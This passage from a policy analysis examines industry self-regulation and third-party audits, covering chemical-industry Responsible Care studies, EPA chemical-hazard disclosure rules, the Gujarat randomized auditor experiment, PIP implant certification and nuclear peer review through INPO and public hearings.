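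This is a large effect, but the details give some reason to doubt its size. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had more accidents than the others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of firm that joins. To make that correction, they used a quirk of pollution law. Some firms had to install controls on hazardous air pollutants whether they joined or not, so joining a code that promised cuts in pollution cost them little extra. The controls, such as incinerators for waste gas, should have had little effect on accidents such as falls or burst vessels.

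The corrected model implies that without the code, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. That is a large gap, even allowing for members' tendency to be bigger and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. The model gives a higher rate, 6.70, for the narrower group of accidents that the code was most likely to prevent. The two figures are inconsistent, because every accident in the narrower group is also in the wider one. The analysis is based on 304 accidents, its main results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

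A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the members' actual rate, that would be a fall of a little under a third. This estimate is easier to believe, although matching can adjust only for differences that researchers can observe. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, used a much broader definition of an accident, counted at least 25,188 at members' facilities after 1990, and found no decline. But a trend among members cannot show what would have happened at the same plants without the code.

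So the code probably reduced accidents somewhat but probably did not reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what each goal cost the company. Accidents lead to legal claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent them by paying attention, which workers have good reason to welcome. Responsible Care was good at getting managers' attention because chief executives signed the annual reports and, at regional meetings, those from leading firms put pressure on the laggards. Cutting routine emissions usually takes new equipment, and a company might get no return on that expense because the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the Inventory.

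This seems right to me as far as ordinary accidents go.

No accident on the scale of Bhopal happened at these plants, so the study cannot show whether such a code makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Outside auditors from 2005

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify its members. The scheme began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Certificates lasted three years. The industry could now reply that its critics had studied a code that no longer existed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's spokesman said that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes.

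Two studies tested for an effect of third-party certification by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

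The most likely reason is what the auditors checked. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that a company had to show it had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard did not set a level of emissions. Michael Power had criticised a very similar kind of audit in 1997. Certification also arrived late, when there was less left for a voluntary scheme to add. Laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the activities in the original code in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Since serious accidents are rare, the accident study could also have missed a modest benefit.

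### What the Toxics Release Inventory changed

The Inventory sets no limit on emissions. A plant with at least ten full-time employees has to report if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The law leaves any response to the people who read the figures. Neighbours can compare their plant with others, newspapers can name the worst polluters, and regulators can decide where to look first. A manager may also learn for the first time how much material the plant is throwing away. People can cite the published figures as evidence when they complain, but the company does not have to answer them.

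From 1987 to 1996 the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 per cent, according to King and Lenox. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. His explanation fits the theory behind the Inventory, but it is hard to prove because all plants above the thresholds had to report, so there is no comparable group of non-reporting plants, and because Congress tightened air pollution law in the same period.

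Part of a reported fall in emissions can also come from changes in reporting. Companies supply their own figures, and the law does not require them to take new measurements for their reports. The reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a fall. If a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,500 the next, it no longer has to report that solvent, so the solvent's emissions seem to vanish although its use has dropped by less than a tenth. The list of chemicals changes too, so King and Lenox used only 246 chemicals that had been on it throughout.

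Other entries in the database show how rough the figures can be. Plants report the ratio of this year's production to last year's, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Readers therefore should not treat the 50 per cent figure as a measurement, although these errors do not establish how much of the reported fall in emissions never happened.

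Reporting habits could also distort the studies of Responsible Care. King and Lenox recognised that members might look dirtier because they report more carefully. If joining the code made a plant count its emissions more fully, part of the 15.9 per cent increase would come from more complete reporting, and correcting for the kind of firm that joins would not remove it. The accident figures probably suffer less from this, because a death or three people in hospital is harder to overlook.

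Despite its faults, the Inventory let outsiders test a claim that companies had until then assessed for themselves. King and Lenox thought that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Publication seems to have helped bring in the auditors, even if they then made no measurable difference.

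### Accident plans and the fear of terrorism

The accident plans contain more sensitive information than the Inventory. Under the Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 1996, a plant holding more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance must send the agency a plan covering its accident history, prevention measures, emergency arrangements and an analysis of the worst possible release. That analysis estimates how far a toxic cloud might travel. A parent can use it to find out whether a school is in range, but it could also help an attacker find the plant where an attack would do the most harm.

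Congress restricted public access to the worst-case analyses in 1999. In April 2000, the Department of Justice reported that even information already public becomes more useful to criminals when it is collected in one place. The EPA assessed the benefits of openness that year and concluded that publishing the plans would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. As a compromise, members of the public can see paper copies in federal reading rooms. Visitors may look up the plants that could affect the area where they live or work, and up to ten others a year.

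The EPA acknowledges in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. Congress had limited access only to the worst-case part of the plans, but the EPA also restricted the rest. To see those other parts, people had to visit a reading room, ask a state or local official who had access, or file a freedom of information request.

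There is little evidence that publication leads to attacks. The EPA cites a database of 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical plants, compiled by Matteo Iaiani and colleagues in 2021, which contains no terrorist attack on such a plant in North America since the 1970s. This is less reassuring than it seems, because for much of that time the information most useful to an attacker either had not been written down or was available only in reading rooms. The Inventory is a better comparison. It has publicly listed which plants handle which toxic chemicals for decades, and the EPA says this has not increased security risks. That is a good argument for publishing chemical names and accident histories, but a weaker one for publishing maps of where a gas cloud would go.

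Since 2017 the rule on public access has changed with each administration:

- In 2017 the EPA decided that anyone could ask a plant for information about its chemical hazards and get it within 45 days. A plant also had to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.
- In 2019 it kept the meetings but withdrew the right to ask, on the ground that the earlier rule had given too little weight to security.
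- In 2024 it restored the right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90 per cent of the worst-case toxic releases. It also put most of the plans' contents online, without the worst-case analyses, in a searchable Public Data Tool.

The tool lasted about a year. Industry lobbyists asked the new administration to "[i]mmediately shut down and remove" it. It was gone by April 2025, when the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) quoted that request in a letter of protest. A spokeswoman said in The Lever's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* that the EPA was "re-evaluating" the tool.

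Residents lost a quick way to find out which plants were near them, what chemicals those plants held and what had gone wrong there before. Researchers and emergency crews lost it too, as EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* pointed out. In theory they can all turn to a local emergency planning committee, which must draw up a response plan and tell residents about chemicals in the area. But a 2023 survey of the states found about 2,550 active committees and about 1,240 that were inactive or of unknown status.

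In February 2026 the EPA proposed to change the rule again. Plants would no longer have to answer requests from their neighbours. The agency would bring back the online tool and write it into the regulations, but without its map, and users could search only by county or plant name. In some ways this would be more open than the 2024 rule, since anyone could look up any plant without asking its owner. The agency also invited comments on taking the tool offline permanently, while acknowledging that this might break the freedom of information law.

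The proposal would also remove a less conspicuous disclosure requirement. Under the 2024 rule, a plant built to an old safety standard had to disclose any recommendation it had declined for closing the gap with the current standard, along with its reasons. Outsiders need this information to challenge a plant's safety, and a list of chemicals is a poor substitute. The EPA also proposed to end, either immediately or after ten years, the requirement for a third-party audit after certain accidents, because it had limited data showing that such audits helped.

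Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, objected on behalf of a network of academics, technologists and non-profit staff that the EPA's proposed rule did not consider recent research, dangers to communities or the suppression of information. Accidental releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). The rise makes this a strange time to relax the rules, but it does not show that more disclosure would have prevented the accidents. There has been little chance to find out, because many provisions of the 2017 rule never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). The EPA now cites the lack of data as a reason to withdraw the provisions that replaced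 them.

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 May 2026. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), and Sidley expected opponents to challenge it in court, as they had challenged each earlier rule.

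## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

The outside auditors that the chemical industry brought in from 2005 probably made little difference because they checked management systems rather than emissions. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did have to measure emissions, but many made up the figures. The plants they inspected chose and paid them. This is the usual arrangement for third-party audits, from company accounts to food safety, and it has become an issue for outside reviewers of AI models too. Gujarat is unusual because its regulator let economists change the arrangement at about half the plants, chosen by lottery, and measure the effect on the reports and the pollution.

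### The market for clean reports

Gujarat's high court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed unable to enforce the pollution limits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked before the researchers changed it. Each plant with high pollution potential hired a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and were supposed to sample the wastewater and the gases from the boiler stack. They sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

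The safeguards looked strict on paper. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a client after three years. The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

In practice, plants shopped around. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

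Manufacturers then asked the high court to scrap the audits because the board never did anything with them. The court refused in 2010. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court ordered the board to act on the reports and put the data "to meaningful use".

### A lottery for auditors

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit by a private firm, and it ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers moved 233 plants to a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one.

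At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or look for a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool they had raised, whether the plant passed or failed. The fee covered the sampling and left a modest profit.

Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a randomly chosen fifth of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which plants would get one.

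In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the backchecks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the quarter in between 40,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old arrangement, which gave the researchers independent readings to compare with the auditors' figures. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants within the legal limit, and 73 per cent in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit, so auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

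Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of the backcheck readings met the standard, but the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. The new arrangement cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Readings continued to bunch just below the limit, so some auditors still understated pollution.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms inspected both plants that had hired them and plants assigned to them by lottery. The same firm tended to report more violations at the plants assigned by lottery, so the difference was not simply due to the researchers recruiting more honest auditors.

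### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28 per cent.

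Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

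The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Pollution fell almost entirely at the worst plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than 50 per cent over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than one case in ten. It did so in more than seven cases in ten when the reading was over ten times the limit.

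The audits reduced pollution only where a true report was likely to have consequences for the plant. They did this without publicity, since the reports went only to the plant and the regulator. Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though they made strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

It is unsurprising that independent auditors do better than those whom the audited firm selects and pays. But in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so regulators had not generally acted on this. It was also not obvious that plants would respond to independent audits by polluting less. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better. He thought the old system a straw man and noted that some Indian states already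 assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. He nevertheless credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

### When a false report pays

The experiment changed several things at once, and with 473 plants it was too small to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show whether the benefit would remain if a regulator left out, for example, the central pool. A small calculation helps explain why the parts might depend on each other.

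Suppose an auditor finds a violation and considers reporting a pass. A false report might bring in future fees worth F, because a satisfied plant hires the auditor again. It also saves S, the cost of sampling, which the auditor can skip if the result is already decided. If the probability of being caught is p, and being caught costs C in fines and lost work, the false report pays when F + S is greater than p × C.

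Suppose, using invented numbers, that F is 20,000 rupees, S is 25,000 and C is 150,000. A regulator that barely reads the reports catches 2 per cent of false ones. Backchecks raise this to 20 per cent if every backcheck of a false report exposes it. Random assignment reduces F to zero because the plant no longer chooses its auditor.

| Who picks the auditor | Backchecks | Gain from a false report (rupees) | Expected cost (rupees) | Better choice for the auditor |
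|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | No | 45,000 | 3,000 | False report |
| Plant | Yes | 45,000 | 30,000 | False report |
| Lottery | No | 25,000 | 3,000 | False report |
| Lottery | Yes | 25,000 | 30,000 | Honest report |

With these numbers, neither reform works alone. Even together they leave a margin of only 5,000 rupees, so a plant that feared closure could defeat them with a slightly larger bribe. Better pay widens the margin because the auditor has more to lose. If C doubled to 300,000 rupees, a plant would have to offer more than 35,000. A large enough C would make backchecks sufficient by themselves.

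Duflo and colleagues reason similarly. They argue that without backchecks, auditors would keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and that if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. This is economic theory rather than an experimental result, but their data offer some hints. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But all those auditors got the new terms at once, so another change at that time could have contributed.

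Backchecks also need something a second team can measure again. Wastewater works because a plant produces more of it every day. No one could have backchecked how many more dives the Titan submersible's hull would survive.

### More inspections, less effect

Some of the same plants took part in another experiment, in which the regulator's own staff did the checking. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at a randomly selected group of plants and required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

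The extra inspectors mostly went to the wrong plants. When the board chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Using a model built on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

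This is an argument for trusting regulators' judgment about which plants to inspect. It is consistent with the audit results, because assigning auditors at random removes the plant's influence, while choosing plants at random discards what the inspectors know. Their knowledge was limited, though. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information on pollution and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Truthful audits are one way to improve monitoring.

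### From Gujarat to the rest of India

The Gujarat board adopted the main idea. 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported the study, says the board's leaders approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and cited the findings in the revised scheme of January 2015. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay for the audits, but the amount is fixed. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might shrink after the study's two years, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

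India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change in August 2025, prescribe random assignment of auditors and bar an auditor from having a financial interest in the project or auditing its own earlier work. But they leave the size of the fee, and how auditors receive it, to later guidelines. An agency must monitor auditors' performance but need not send a second team to repeat the measurements. The rules also mention audits that the project's owner assigns, so it is not clear which audits must be assigned at random.

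Policy Circle's commentary on the rules, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, called for pooled fees, repeat audits by regulators where the risk is greatest, and corrective work with a budget and a deadline in response to audit findings. The calculation above suggests that the repeat audits matter most, because without them an auditor in the example still gains by inventing the readings, even when assigned at random.

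The public will be able to look up the names of registered auditors, but the rules do not provide for publishing the audits. The rules also make it professional misconduct for an auditor to disclose confidential information about a project without authority. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's normally prevails, with written reasons and a senior officer's approval. This protects plants from careless auditors, but an inspector under industry influence can also overrule an honest auditor without residents learning of the disagreement.

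*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reported in June that India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, had presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining. They might catch a licensed mine that digs beyond its boundary, but are less likely to catch one that never applied for a licence.

Since 2017, the pollution board in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra has published ratings of large plants, from one star to five, based on government tests of their particle emissions. J-PAL reports pilot results suggesting that plants with public ratings are more likely to receive legally actionable notices from the regulator. If this holds up, part of the effect of disclosure is to make it harder for the regulator to ignore violations that everyone can see.

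### The implants that nobody tested

Gujarat's auditors could have found the violations easily enough. For years, a European certifier failed to notice that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade.

EU law requires high-risk medical devices to have a check by a notified body as well as the maker's own declaration. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to do these checks. The manufacturer picks the notified body and pays it. PIP picked TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

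According to the National Law Review, TÜV had to audit PIP's quality management system, examine the design of the implants and keep the company under surveillance after the product went on sale. A quality management system is the set of procedures and records a manufacturer uses to ensure that each implant matches the approved design. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not check the company's business records or have implants tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV. In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory and found the industrial silicone.

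PIP became insolvent, so women who wanted compensation turned to the certifier, TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from it. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone, and that TÜV should have made unannounced visits.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the patients who receive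 the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether those patients could claim damages directly from a notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

This is a defensible reading of the directive, because a duty to uncover every fraud would make certification slower and more expensive for honest companies too. But TÜV had to look harder only once it had evidence, and a company that knows the date of an inspection can usually make sure inspectors find none.

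Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, had already observed that national courts disagreed about how much certifiers had to do. A notified body could therefore meet its obligations in one country and be negligent in another for the same visits to the same factory.

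PIP chose and paid its certifier, just as Gujarat's plants did, but the Gujarat results do not apply directly. Nothing in the Schmitt case suggests that TÜV knew about the silicone and kept quiet to keep a client. If PIP deceived TÜV, it would probably also have deceived a randomly assigned, fixed-fee certifier that announced its visits and read only the paperwork PIP prepared. The equivalent of a backcheck, such as taking implants from a hospital shelf and analysing the gel, would have had a better chance of detecting the fraud. The money may still have mattered indirectly, since manufacturers would have been less likely to choose a notified body that turned up unannounced and demanded invoices.

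The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. Manufacturers still choose the notified body and pay its fees.

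## Confidential peer review and public hearings in nuclear power

American nuclear plants also pay for their inspectors, who come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body the plants' owners set up and control. The plants keep most of the findings secret. People who study industrial safety often cite INPO as the best example of an industry policing itself, even though the Gujarat experiment suggests that such an arrangement would work badly. The industry has also long been subject to the opposite method, public hearings in which members of the public can dispute a reactor's safety and question the experts who vouch for it.

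### An inspectorate that belongs to the inspected

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation got out, but utilities later canceled nearly 100 planned or partly built plants. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. Nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island about that incident.

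The operating companies founded INPO that December, partly to spread such lessons. By 2010 it had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, and it inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites about every two years. Each inspection team has around 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site, where it also watches the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

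Once a year, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a room without their staff and shows them every site's grade. In 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and between 10 and 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at that meeting. A 5 means the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

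The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends its full report only to the company that runs the plant. It circulates useful lessons to its other members without naming the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read the reports at the plants, and INPO tells it about serious problems. The public sees neither the reports nor the grades.

A better grade also lowers a plant's insurance premium. The companies insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which expects its customers to belong to INPO. The insurance covers the owner's own losses, such as damaged equipment and decontamination. A law limits what the owner would owe to its neighbours, so the premiums reflect only part of the harm an accident could do.

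### Why secrecy might help

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the American political scientist Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain why the companies put up with this. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had operated independently, and many ran a reactor much as they ran a coal plant. They learned from the accident that a meltdown at any plant could end the whole industry. Each company was therefore hostage to the worst operator among them, and had a selfish reason to want that operator inspected and, if necessary, humiliated.

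Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and their Responsible Care code relied on pressure among chief executives, yet it did not reduce pollution. INPO differs in ways that probably matter. Its members do not grade themselves, and its inspectors watch people run the reactor and also read the procedures. It had 26 member companies in 2010, few enough for the chief executives to know one another.

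INPO sent its reports to every member until the 1980s. In 2010 its president, James Ellis, said that confidentiality had made discussions of a plant's problems more open. Inspectors depend on that openness because they learn much of what they know from the plant's staff. Some AI companies now give outside evaluators confidential access for similar reasons. Poor INPO grades still embarrass utility executives, because the people who see them are the ones whose respect the executives want.

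This is a good argument for keeping the reports private, but a weaker one for hiding the grades, since a single digit does not reveal who told the inspectors what. A panel of senior utility executives made roughly this distinction in 1985, when it recommended that INPO publicly name the excellent plants and the ones that needed special attention. The industry accepted all of the panel's recommendations except this one. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also wanted the chronic poor performers named. An advocacy group linked to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader spent years in court trying to get reports that INPO had shared with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and lost in 1993. Rees got his INPO documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that has to answer freedom of information requests because the federal government owns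 it.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on what happened at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems "longstanding", according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO scheduled more inspections, met the company's managers and wrote increasingly worried letters, but operators continued to sleep on duty. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

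Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan for restarting the plant. INPO convened a panel of executives from other utilities, who condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's management so harshly that several of its top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, other chief executives could no longer assume that a bad report would stay between them and INPO.

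Rees's theory fits the second half of this story better than the first. INPO spotted the trouble early and told the people who could fix it, but for 27 months they did not fix it. They began to take it seriously when the regulator stopped the reactors. However, regulators do not usually get a utility's leadership replaced, and it seems unlikely that the NRC could have done so alone. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but Ellis said it had pressed operators into shutting down or delaying a restart several times in its first 15 years. Those operators knew that INPO could take its concerns to the NRC.

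Ellis also gave figures for the whole industry. In the early 1980s a typical US plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced running non-stop at full power, and it shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 the typical plant produced more than 91 per cent, had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and exposed its workforce to about a sixth of the earlier radiation dose.

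These improvements are large, and fewer automatic shutdowns mean that safety equipment is needed less often. It is difficult to tell how much INPO contributed. Every US operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The companies also had a financial reason to keep their plants running, because an idle reactor earns nothing. The figures also do not measure the chance of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare for a count to show how likely they are.

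### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor found a cavity in the lid of the vessel that holds the core. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993 that severe corrosion of this kind was unlikely, because plant staff would notice a leak long before the acid did much damage. The NRC agreed, but the leak at Davis-Besse went on for years. A photograph from April 2000 already showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid, but the people who saw it did not draw the right conclusion.

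An NRC task force judged the near-miss preventable for reasons listed in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, including the owner's failure to give safety problems enough attention. The task force also blamed the NRC, the owner and the rest of the industry for not following up what had happened at other plants. The industry had created INPO largely to do this follow-up. Visiting peers are good at noticing when one plant falls below the standard of the others, but less likely to question a belief the whole industry shares.

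The NRC did little better. In late 2001 its staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had done so largely to spare the company the expense. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

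### TEPCO and Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) deceived its regulator for much longer. In August 2002 the Japanese government disclosed that the company appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records in 29 cases, some of them involving cracks in the steel shroud around a reactor's core. Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, had reported the falsification to the government two years earlier. The regulator gave his name to TEPCO and let the company investigate. TEPCO's top executives resigned over the scandal, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

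On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave there could exceed 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. TEPCO did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the tsunami. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO had captured its regulator, which belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. Regulators had let the company put off safety work that both sides knew was needed.

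TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident to organise confidential reviews much like INPO's. Other Japanese utilities had a motive to restrain TEPCO, because an accident at one company's plant could affect them all. The Fukushima accident eventually led to the closure of every reactor in the country for a time. But the other utilities could not force TEPCO to build a higher wall. In the United States, the NRC could close a plant when persuasion failed, as it did at Peach Bottom. Confidential peer review looks much weaker without a regulator of that kind, and it can miss problems even with one, as it did at Davis-Besse.

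### Who may object to a reactor

Public hearings are meant to bring in people who do not share the industry's beliefs or interests. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, required one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. A board of one administrative law expert and two technical experts held public hearings and ruled on the application. Similar boards still hear disputes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work.

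To take part, a person or group has to show that the reactor could affect them. The boards generally presume this for anyone living within about 50 miles. The participant, called an intervener, normally has 60 days from the public notice to submit at least one "contention". This is a specific objection to the application, supported by facts or expert opinion, about something the NRC has to decide in that case. The board decides whether to admit it. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners who head the agency and then to a federal court.

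Stating a fear of radiation does not count as a contention, and arguing that the NRC's own rules are too weak counts only in special circumstances. The limit on challenging rules saves the boards from arguing about the same rule at every plant. It also means that if a rule is wrong, an owner can answer a sound objection by showing that the reactor complies with the rule.

In 1971, Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, came across a notice giving the public 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. He persuaded the Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to file a petition, which it did hours before the deadline. When the group criticized the reactor's emergency cooling system, the owner replied that the system met the Atomic Energy Commission's criteria, so the group would have to challenge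 the criteria themselves.

### The core-cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the material in its core is still radioactive. The historian J. Samuel Walker, in *Three Mile Island* (2004), puts this heat at up to 7 per cent of the heat at full power. For a large reactor, that is around 200 million watts. If a big pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel starts to melt. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that the containment building might not hold in a meltdown, so safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling.

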